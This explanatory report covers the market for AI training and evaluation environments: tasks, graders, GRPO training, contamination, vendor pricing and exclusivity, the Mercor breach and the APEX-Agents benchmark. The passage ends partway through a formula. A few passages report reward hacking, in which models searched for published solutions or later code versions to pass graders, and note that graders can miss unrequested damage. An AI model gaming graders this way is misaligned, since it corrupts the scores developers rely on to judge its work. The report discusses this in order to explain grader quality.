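# Proprietary and open evaluation environments in AI development

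## What an environment is, and which parts of it can be open

In AI development, an environment is a simulated setting in which a model acts and its actions have effects. It might be a folder of code with a terminal, a copy of a shopping website, or a spreadsheet program with a workbook open. Developers use environments both to train models and to test them. A growing number of vendors build environments, tasks or expert data and sell them to frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of this trade happens out of public view. An environment is open if anyone may inspect and run its code, tasks and graders, and proprietary if only the owner and paying customers can see its tasks or graders.

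A task is one assignment inside an environment. It consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the program, rubric or judging model that scores the attempt. Many tasks can share one environment. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at vendors and AI laboratories for the research institute Epoch AI. They found that one imitation of an office program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds just one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models by score.

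A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to show it the instruction, pass its commands to the spreadsheet or terminal, return the results and stop it when it runs out of turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides the harness into an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and adds up the results, and an agent harness, which lets the model use tools. It also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the attempt ends. In a flight-booking task, for example, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, regardless of whether the model says it has booked the flight.

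People in the field draw these boundaries differently. The company Prime Intellect, which maintains an open library for building environments, counts the task inputs, the harness and the scoring rule as parts of the environment. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), which announced a joint project with Meta, lists tools, programming interfaces, credentials and the place where code runs. Barber and Denain treat the task and its grader as separate from the environment. This narrower sense works better for questions about openness, because an owner can publish any one of these parts and withhold the others.

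### One spreadsheet task, run as a test and as training

*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment built around Microsoft Excel and includes an attempt short enough to follow by hand. The starting workbook has two sheets, with the same street address in cell B1 of both. Cell D1 is blank on the first sheet and holds 15100 on the second. The model's task is to copy D1 from the second sheet to the first if the two addresses match.

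The model may use eight tools: find cells, inspect a range, fill in a formula, clear a range, delete rows, delete columns, recalculate and read back, and run Python code. The harness prompt instructs it to inspect first, make the smallest edit that works, and verify the result. In one turn, the model may make up to twenty read-only calls but only one call that changes the file. In the printed attempt, the model compared the two addresses, looked up the 15100, and ran a few lines of Python that wrote the number into the blank cell and reopened the file to check it.

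The grader then opens the finished workbook in Excel, recalculates it, and compares the answer cells with those in a reference workbook. It rounds numbers to two decimal places and dates to the nearest day, and it treats empty text as a blank cell. The score is 1 if every answer cell matches and 0 otherwise.

When an environment is used as a test, the tester records the score and the model doesn't change. Chi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 this way on the 912 tasks of *SpreadsheetBench* (2024), a public benchmark drawn from online Excel forums. This small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) had a Pass@1 of 12.0%, meaning it solved that share of the tasks with one attempt at each.

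Run as training, the same instruction goes to the model several times over. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two succeed. Chi and colleagues trained with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which judges each attempt against the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the grader's score for attempt $i$ and $n$ is the number of attempts. The average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. (The usual form also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which changes the sizes but not the signs.) The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. Training uses the same workbook, instruction, tools and grader as the test, and differs only in how the score is used.

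Over 60 such updates, which drew on a pool of 5,928 training tasks, the model's Pass@1 on SpreadsheetBench rose from 19.3% to 23.4%. It had already risen from 12.0% to 19.3% without training, through a harness written for spreadsheets and a fuller set of tools. Nearly two thirds of the total gain therefore came from software around the model.

A hobbyist's walkthrough, *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), used a single open environment to test a very small model on sorting names alphabetically, train it, and test it again. The average score rose from 0.403 to 0.578. That comparison used five prompts with three attempts each, and the scores varied so much between attempts that the author could not rule out luck. A larger rerun confirmed the gain.

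The meaning of a score depends on what the grader checks. The Excel grader above reads only the answer cells, so a model that copied the number correctly but wiped the rest of the second sheet would still score 1. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a later benchmark of business workbooks, reports both the share of target cells that are right and the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook is right, including those the model should have left alone. On financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.69% by the first measure and 34% by the second. A judging model can also check for this kind of damage. *DUET* (2026) prints instructions for the grader to compare the output with the original file cell by cell and count unrequested changes as defects.

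Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task requires. In the spreadsheet task, a model could do this if someone left the reference workbook in a folder it can read. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that searched for a published solution or looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair, and they consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. SpreadsheetBench partly guards against it because a solution should work on several versions of the workbook, so typing in 15100 fails if any version holds a different number.

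### What training needs and what a test needs

GRPO learns from differences in score between the attempts in a group. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. With a pass rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a pass rate of 2%, that chance is about 15% for eight attempts and 73% for sixty-four. This fits the requests of several of Barber and Denain's interviewees, who wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no attempt solves may also be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

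At the other end, a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, all eight attempts succeed only about 6% of the time, so most groups still contain both successes and failures for the model to learn from. The ceiling looks like a decision to spend computing power on harder tasks. One interviewee suggested keeping a mixture, with some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because tasks that look impossible at first become learnable as training goes on. The right difficulty therefore depends on the model, and a frontier model may learn nothing from a task that suits a small open-weight one.

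A test places looser demands on difficulty than training does, but much stricter demands on novelty. Once a model has trained on the address task, a score of 1 may show only that it remembers the edit. Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, or within its reach during the test. The usual defence is a held-out set, a group of tasks that developers keep out of training and use as a test. A dev set contains tasks of the same kind as a benchmark's, but they are for training or tuning and do not belong to the benchmark. SpreadsheetBench was built from Excel forums and published in June 2024. Chi and colleagues took their training tasks from forum posts made after 1 January 2024, which probably limits the overlap with that benchmark. An environment that generates its tasks, like the name-sorting one, can draw new names for each run.

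Grader mistakes also do different harm in testing and training. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. A bad grader in a test produces a misleading score that someone can later correct, but in training the same grader would have pushed the model away from sensible rounding, and the effect would have stayed in its weights.

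Most of the demand appears to be for training. An employee of one vendor told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning (training by scored trial and error) outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10–20 to 1. That is one person's impression of one company's requests, though Barber and Denain also describe training as the primary use. In a third use, developers collect successful transcripts and train a model to imitate them, which requires only one good attempt per task. Vendors do not always know how a customer will use an environment. One founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" how buyers divide their environments between imitation and reinforcement learning.

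### How environments became training material for language models

Environments began as shared research tools. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a collection of tasks with a common programming interface and a website where researchers posted scores for each task. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source library that carried this interface forward. Researchers could download the test, the scoring rule and often the competing methods.

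From InstructGPT in 2022 onwards, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly to fit them to human preferences, with no files or software for the models to act on. Public coding benchmarks supplied these. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gave models real bug reports from open-source projects and ran each project's own tests on the proposed repair. Because these tests run automatically, they can mark repairs thousands of times a day, as training requires.

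OpenAI's o1 model marked a turning point in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning. On a hard American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The following week, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about the training. DeepSeek then made a version of the method public with its R1 model, combining GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with answers that a fixed rule can check. Laboratories moved on from mathematics and code to office work such as expense reports, customer databases and spreadsheets. Once the method was widely known, good tasks became one of the scarce resources, and Barber and Denain call creating them a key bottleneck.

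### The layers that can be open or closed

An environment in use has at least seven layers, and each can be open while its neighbours are closed.

| Layer | In the spreadsheet example | What an outsider can do only if it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The general library that runs many attempts and applies the updates | Adapt the library, and build new environments that work with it without the owner's permission |
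| Environment code | The workspace, the tools and the connection to Excel | Recreate the starting conditions and check whether answers lie within the model's reach |
| Tasks | The two-sheet workbook and the instruction | Judge whether the instructions are clear and resemble real work; search training data for copies |
| Graders and reference answers | The cell comparison and the finished workbook | Find right answers that the grader rejects and wrong ones that it accepts |
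| Harness | The prompt, the rules for calling tools and the turn limit | Repeat a score under the same conditions and separate the model's contribution from the harness's |
| Records of attempts | The model's steps and the workbook it produced | See how the model earned its score, spot reward hacking, and rescore old attempts with a corrected grader |
| Model | The downloadable weights of Qwen3-4B | Keep the same version for later tests, and train it further on one's own machines |

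Open tasks and reference answers have repeatedly let outsiders find faults in benchmarks. Shortcut (2025), a company that sells a spreadsheet agent, reviewed SpreadsheetBench and found vague instructions, questions with several valid answers, and formulas such as TODAY that give a different result each day. In all these cases, a strict comparison with one reference workbook can mark valid answers wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. Closed benchmarks may have faults at a similar rate, but only their owners and customers can check.

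Publishing the tasks does not make the scores on them checkable. Shortcut's copy of the October 2025 SpreadsheetBench leaderboard marked the entries from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "Unverified". Shortcut had an interest in the comparison because its own product ranked first, with the only verified result. The SpreadsheetBench organisers ask each entrant for an online interface that can regenerate its results. They can then repeat a run without the weights or the harness code, but they cannot tell whether the model or the harness produced the score.

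The harness can change a model's score considerably. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested GLM-5 with four harnesses and changed nothing else. The model scored 15.45% with the benchmark's own harness, 14.20% with Claude Code, and 8.66% with each of two other coding harnesses. The comparison covered only 50 tasks, so the widest gap amounts to three or four tasks, but it is as large as many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

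An open environment can also depend on proprietary software. Chi and colleagues committed to releasing their data, environment, harness and training code, in contrast to the internal benchmarks and closed training pipelines behind the frontier laboratories' spreadsheet agents. But their grader needs a Windows machine running Microsoft Excel. They rejected free substitutes because missing functions and small differences in calculation would have changed which attempts counted as correct.

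## How environments are commissioned, priced and kept secret

Chi and colleagues could collect their spreadsheet tasks from public forums. Much less public material exists for tasks such as reviewing a company's accounts or running a customer database, so frontier laboratories that want their models to do this work pay people to make the tasks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. They describe most of these companies as closed suppliers that serve the laboratories under exclusive contracts.

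### From the request to the training run

When a laboratory wants its model to make better slide decks, a single researcher may order the environment. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, individual teams and researchers often sign their own contracts with vendors, while OpenAI manages its vendors through a central data team. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. They think that, to keep this manageable, Anthropic requires vendors in most domains to use specified sandbox frameworks (software that isolates the place where the model acts) and has built a platform for dealing with them. Orders are sensitive even before anyone has written a task, because they reveal where a laboratory's models are weak and what it plans to improve next.

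The vendor's engineers then build the setting, in this case a working imitation of PowerPoint. They can also combine imitations of several programs, such as Slack, a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can message the model halfway through a job and change the request. Quality varies a lot. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors have a language model write a copy of a website, and that the result is buggy and useless for training.

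Coding environments are commissioned differently because an existing software project already supplies the setting. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes vendors spending heavily on companies' private code, with its history of bugs and repairs. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers also acquire defunct startups for their code. They describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, used a program to turn such histories into tasks, starting with about 450,000 proposed code changes. The program kept a change only if at least one test failed before the repair, every failing test passed after it, and the repair broke nothing that had worked before. These and other filters left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting pool. Buyers also value private code because a model is less likely to have seen the repairs already.

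Experts write the tasks for slide decks, law or medicine. Firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake recruit them, usually for at least three months. A consultant might write the instruction, a model answer, and either a rubric or a strict automatic check for scoring attempts. The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco's youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025) reported that Mercor paid up to $200 an hour to contractors, many of whom had doctorates, law degrees or careers in finance. The confidential material now includes the tasks, answers and rubrics, and keeping it secret depends on thousands of freelancers as well as the vendor's own staff.

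Before delivery, a second expert may attempt the task without seeing the answer. The vendor also looks for ways to cheat the grader. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Others found it harder to manage experts than to find them, partly because a contractor may secretly use a language model to do the writing. The vendor must then match the task's difficulty to the customer's model. If the laboratory shares an unreleased model's pass rates for this purpose, the vendor learns something about that model's strength, so the pass rates are also kept secret.

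The finished product often arrives as a Docker container, a package that holds the software and everything it needs to run. Some buyers check it again. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data vendors, reports that model developers there run ablations, training with and without a batch of data to see whether it helps, and that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

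After delivering an environment, the vendor knows little about what happens to it, including whether the customer uses it for reinforcement learning or imitation. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to use imitation, because adding examples to a training mix is easier than running reinforcement learning at scale. Kourabi and Patel say that laboratories reuse website copies for later models and feed records of old attempts into other stages of training. So even the vendor may not know which models learned from its environment.

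### What the tasks cost

Barber and Denain's 2026 study is the most detailed public account of prices. They spoke to nine people on calls, received written answers from another nine, and checked their findings with four more, who added no material. The interviewees worked at environment startups, frontier laboratories, and "neolabs" (newer model developers such as the code-editor company Cursor). Barber and Denain don't name them or claim to have sampled the industry at random, so the figures are best read as industry estimates.

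| What the laboratory buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200–2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely | Barber and Denain |
| One contract | Often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
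| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

Some of these numbers have independent support. Several interviewees agreed on the range for a task, and two founders separately gave the same premium for exclusivity. The Information also reports contracts worth between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars. The figure of $300,000 for a complex product comes from only one person.

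At these rates, 1,000 tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million. A laboratory that wants exclusive use of them pays four to five times as much, or between $800,000 and $10 million. Building the software the tasks run in may cost extra.

The computing power can cost more than the tasks. Mechanize, a vendor that specialises in software engineering, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. For 1,000 tasks, the total is $2.4 million, which is above the top of the non-exclusive range. A laboratory that saves $1,000 by buying a task with a weak grader may therefore waste about $2,400 training on it. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument, which would justify higher prices for tasks, but the comparison helps explain why buyers care so much about quality.

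The cost of expert labour also limits what a task can contain. At $200 an hour, the price of a $2,000 task covers ten hours of work, leaving nothing for checking or for the vendor. A $200 task must take less than an hour, use cheaper labour, or be generated largely by a program. Extracting tasks automatically from existing sources looks attractive by comparison. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. Buying that many from a vendor at $200–2,000 each would have cost roughly $5 million to $49 million.

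Prices in China are quoted per record or per work session. Huxiu's sources quote 1,000–3,000 yuan (roughly $140–430, at seven yuan to the dollar) for a single record of a user's behavior in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a work session with every operation included. These records are raw material for building environments and for training models by imitation, so their prices aren't directly comparable to the price of a task and its grader.

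The laboratories' total spending is harder to establish. The best-known figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion or more on environments over a year. In the same month, Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading laboratory was actually spending roughly $1 billion a year, but on data annotation of every kind.

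Vendors' sales are probably a firmer guide, because they refer to money that customers pay. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reported in November that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had announced $250 million in gross sales for the company's latest month, which would be $3 billion over a year. But the figure is the company's own, and it covers everything Mercor sells to more than 100 customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) also explained that Mercor's reported revenue counts everything customers pay for training data, including the large share that Mercor passes on to its experts.

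AI laboratories together probably spend several billion dollars a year on training and test data from outside experts. How much of that goes to environments is unknown. Computing is a much larger expense. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

### Why a vendor keeps its tasks from everyone else

Almost all the cost of an environment lies in making the first copy. ChinaTalk puts the cost of supplying a second customer at practically zero, so an exclusive contract has to compensate the vendor for sales it gives up. If the ordinary price is $P$, then $N$ separate customers bring in $NP$, while one exclusive customer pays $kP$, where $k$ is 4 or 5. The exclusive deal earns more whenever

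$$k > N$$

that is, when the vendor expects to find fewer than four or five buyers. Most vendors are in that position. Kourabi and Patel found that almost all of the startups had fewer than 20 employees and focused on one to three customers. A vendor that could sell to three laboratories earns $3P$ without exclusivity and at least $4P$ with it.

The premium for exclusivity keeps rivals from training on the same tasks and from working out the laboratory's training priorities from the vendor's catalogue. It also denies them a way to save computing time. Many environments on the market are poor, and rivals can avoid the computing time needed to test them by buying ones that another laboratory already uses. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories have bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because those products were already proven.

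Vendors have little reason to publish their tasks. An exclusive contract rules it out, and without one, a free copy would undercut the remaining sales. Environments also lose their value quickly. Jerry Wu, who runs the finance vendor Halluminate, estimates that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep stretching frontier models. According to ChinaTalk, this decay gives vendors a reason to sell a product to as many customers as possible while it is still worth something.

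Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which summarises an investigation by the American edition of Forbes, describes ready-made datasets that vendors sell to several buyers at higher profit margins. Some vendors confirmed to Forbes that they do not disclose their customers. The six largest Chinese laboratories reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this figure covers data services in general and that the sources give no separate estimate for environments. ChinaTalk relays reports that the vendor AfterQuery gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China, while Mercor got 2% of its revenue there in the second quarter of 2026.

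An exclusive contract covers the product but not what the vendor learned while making it. A vendor that can't resell its copy of PowerPoint can still avoid the same mistakes when it builds the next one. Surge advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". The practice has caused public quarrels in the industry. Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* in December 2026 that the founders of Scale AI and micro1, another data vendor, had attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody denied that Mercor helps anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Both critics compete with Mercor, but their complaint is consistent with what ChinaTalk found about shared know-how.

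### Meta's stake in Scale AI, and the move in-house

Exclusivity offers little protection if a competitor owns part of the vendor. Scale AI was once one of the laboratories' largest data suppliers, and Kourabi and Patel put its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and several other key employees.

Several laboratories then mostly stopped using Scale. Kourabi and Patel explain this as an effort to keep Meta from seeing which data the laboratories wanted most. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, then Scale's largest customer, was among the customers planning to leave. None of these accounts describes a leak to Meta.

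The split may not have been complete. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) still named Google DeepMind as a Scale customer in February 2026, alongside Meta and Apple. Scale's head of product for agents and environments said that more than half of the company's training work by then involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. SiliconANGLE suggested that Scale's former customers may have contributed to Mercor's growth in 2025, when its annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March to more than $450 million in September.

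Laboratories can also build environments themselves instead of buying them. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Their interviewees said that laboratories do this to avoid paying the vendor's margin, to keep their training priorities confidential, and to use expertise they already have, especially in AI research. OpenAI is building its own team for human data, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has recruited "AI tutors" since its launch. Google owns Sheets, Slides and Docs, so it does not need to build imitations of them, although Kourabi and Patel think that internal politics have slowed its use of what it knows about the products' users.

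Some laboratories work with software companies. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think these companies often help create environments or tasks, but the details are private.

Vendors remain useful when a laboratory needs many tasks quickly, since they can staff a project faster than the laboratory can hire. Environments built in-house are even harder for outsiders to study than those bought from vendors, because there is no seller or second customer to interview, and the only record of what an environment contained may be held by the laboratory that trained on it.

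### The vendors in late 2026

Mercor, which began as a recruitment platform, is now one of the largest vendors. It raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The Information, citing documents, has reported that Mercor's growth relies on the biggest AI companies. Its co-founder Brendan Foody wants to widen the customer base. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) describes his plan to sell the same testing and training services to ordinary businesses, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to win more clients, including Chinese model developers. Mercor also publishes its own benchmark, APEX-Agents.

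In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds imitations of Excel, Salesforce and Slack for models to practise in. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, explains that Mercor's experts write the tasks and rubrics, while Deeptune builds the applications in which the tasks run. One company can now handle most of the order described earlier. Foody, Mercor's founder, had personally invested in Deeptune months before and said that a possible acquisition was the main reason. Neither company disclosed the price. Salesforce, whose product Deeptune imitates, joined Mercor's funding round in November.

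Two competitors, Surge and Scale AI, may still be worth more. NDTV cites a Forbes estimate of about $24 billion for Surge and puts Scale AI at about $29 billion at the time of Meta's purchase. The ranking is uncertain because the first figure is an estimate and the second comes from a deal more than a year old. Kourabi and Patel thought Surge's annual revenue was close to $1 billion in January 2026. Turing, another established data company, has focused on copies of websites and applications, while Mechanize concentrates on software engineering tasks.

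China's industry is younger. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was negotiating to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as the rumoured lead investor. At the start of the year, Kourabi and Patel described Chinese investors' attempts to create cheaper domestic suppliers.

Vendors to frontier laboratories can be small. Halluminate, which sells environments for financial work, has nine employees. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), Wu says that four of the top five closed-source American laboratories are paying customers. He also says that the company is profitable and that its annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures, which would be around $5 million per employee. A network of outside experts supplies much of the knowledge, which helps explain the high revenue per employee. Shao names none of the customers,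 so these claims rest on Wu's account.

Halluminate uses its benchmark to help decide what to build. In August 2026, the company gave seven frontier models 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals, which required them to examine a company before its purchase. One task required changes to a contract on the basis of 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, with terms that changed along the way. The best model averaged 51%. Models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis, or relied on information that a later message had replaced. Halluminate turns such failures into training environments, so the benchmark also helps it predict what laboratories will want to buy. This is sensible for training, but it means that the same company sets the test and sells practice for it.

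People who work for the buyers also own shares in some of the sellers. Wu says that individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Halluminate. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms with their code, email and support tickets. According to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026), it raised $40 million from backers including employees of the same three companies and Google DeepMind's Jeff Dean. There is no evidence that any of these investors ordered from a company they part-own. But where individual researchers can choose vendors, outsiders cannot check for a conflict of interest.

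### The Mercor breach

A break-in at Mercor in spring 2026 gave an unusual view of what this secrecy protects. It began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP obtained a maintainer's credentials and published two malicious versions of the library on 27 March, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). These versions were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed them.

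Mercor confirmed the incident, saying that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had moved to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were examining it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company did not answer specific questions about what the hackers claimed to have.

Those claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It posted samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal tickets, and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Most of the allegedly stolen data, by volume, was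 personal material about contractors. Thousands of written tasks and rubrics would take up very little space, so these sizes don't show how much the data would reveal about AI training.

The least certain part is whether customers' secrets leaked. In April, Nolan wrote that reports of the breach exposing customers' datasets and projects were unconfirmed. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, wrote that it was unclear how much expert data or information about training methods had leaked. By July, Lazarus stated as fact that the stolen records showed how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement learning pipelines, but she quoted no confirmation from Mercor or either customer.

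Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report relayed by The Next Web, and made no public comment. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects. Anthropic did not comment publicly on its own exposure. A class action filed on 1 April accuses Mercor of inadequate security and alleges that more than 40,000 people face a risk of identity theft and fraud.

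The laboratories worried mainly about losing their methods as well as the tasks. The Next Web lists rules for selecting data, instructions for labelling it, and training strategies as possible losses. The rules behind a stolen dataset would help a competitor make more datasets. Because Mercor works for several rivals at once, one break-in could expose them all.

Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for non-exclusive use of the stolen data. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at the time. If the files included a substantial share of its projects, the tasks alone could have given a buyer months of expert work for less than what Mercor paid its contractors in a day.

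Customers do not seem to have left Mercor after the breach. Foody told Lazarus in July that every frontier laboratory had expanded its business with the company since then, and that annualised revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months. He also said that all of the "Magnificent Seven" American technology companies except Tesla were customers, which would include Meta. Lazarus quoted no customer confirming this, but such growth would be hard to explain if the largest buyers had left. Scale lost much of its laboratory business without any reported leak, perhaps because ownership by a competitor is harder for a vendor to fix than weak security.

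## What bought training tasks do to benchmark scores

Mercor sells training tasks to laboratories and also publishes APEX-Agents, a benchmark on which the laboratories' models compete. The tasks for sale have the same form as the benchmark tasks. In each of three experiments in 2026, models scored higher on the benchmark after training on the commercial tasks. The higher scores could mean that the models became better at professional work in general, but they could also mean that the models adapted to the way Mercor writes and grades its tasks.

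### The benchmark and the tasks for sale

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, 160 for each profession. The tasks share 33 "worlds", which are simulated projects with an average of 166 files each and working applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets. To build each world, a team of professionals spent five to ten days on an invented assignment while one of them played the client. The emails and drafts in the world are by-products of that work. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in a valuation model and an earnings figure in another file.

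Each task has a rubric of one to ten statements, about four on average, and a judging model marks each statement as met or not met. An attempt passes only if it meets every statement, and Pass@1 is the share of attempts that pass. The mean score is the average share of statements met, so it also gives credit for partly finished work. The judging model agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 statements that the experts had marked independently. When the benchmark came out in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led with a Pass@1 of 24.0%, and both open-weight models in the comparison scored under 5%.

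Mercor published the 480 tasks with their rubrics, reference answers and files, as well as the harness. The training tasks are a commercial product. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the benchmark's public leaderboard page, offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts, in over 30 fields. (The page also says that the full benchmark stays private so that nobody can train on it, which contradicts both the 2026 paper and another passage on the same page.)

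### Three rounds of training

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, January 2026) reported the first experiment. Mercor supplied a dev set of 874 tasks in 50 worlds, none of which appeared in the benchmark. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, used the dev set for a single pass of reinforcement learning on GLM 4.6, an open-weight model. Training nearly doubled the model's Pass@1, from 3.8%, and its mean score, from 12.1%. In corporate law, Pass@1 tripled. These multiples sound large because the starting point was low. A Pass@1 of 3.8% is about 18 of the 480 benchmark tasks, so the trained model solved at most 18 more in an average run.

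One task was to determine whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with American tax law. The untrained model read the payment schedule and the tax returns, accepted them without checking, and wrote a polished memo that wrongly approved the payments. The trained model used nine steps to read the tax code and checked the sums with short programs. It found that one shareholder had received too much in two separate years.

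In February, Applied Compute trained a newer model, GLM-4.7, on almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that the trained model, AC-Small, ranked fourth on the leaderboard by mean score, while GLM-4.7 ranked 17th. AC-Small ranked first in corporate law, with a Pass@1 of 26.6% and a mean score of 54.8%. It ran code in 98% of its attempts, up from 19% for GLM-4.7, and needed an average of 43 steps, down from 72. GLM-4.7 had also sometimes repeated the same broken command over and over.

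According to a footnote, the untrained models on the leaderboard used a different harness from AC-Small. Foody and colleagues say that their harness was richer and often improves performance. If so, the comparison may understate the effect of training. But a harness can also limit a model's performance, and Mercor's next experiment measured by how much.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes the September round, which used 1,928 tasks and publicly available training software. Pass@1 rose from 16.11% to 27.29% for the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (397 billion parameters), and a model with 35 billion parameters gained a similar number of points. Before any training, the team had read failed attempts and repaired the harness. The PowerPoint tool had been returning an empty result even when it worked, and the PDF reader had scrambled tables with several columns.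 Repairs of this kind raised the smaller model's mean score from 22.74% to 28.69%. Mercor considers that gain roughly equal to what one pass of training would have added without the repairs. When a comparison changes both the harness and the model, as February's did, a gain that looks like learning can therefore come from software repairs, and software faults can hide what the model has learned.

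Mercor also used the benchmark to choose the training method for the large model, by trying several versions on the smaller model and comparing their scores on the 480 benchmark tasks. This tends to inflate the final score even though no benchmark task enters the training data. The effect here is probably modest, because the best single change added 3.9 points on the smaller model and a better training method should also improve scores on other tests.

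### General skill and familiarity

The gain on a vendor's own benchmark can be written as

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = G + F$$

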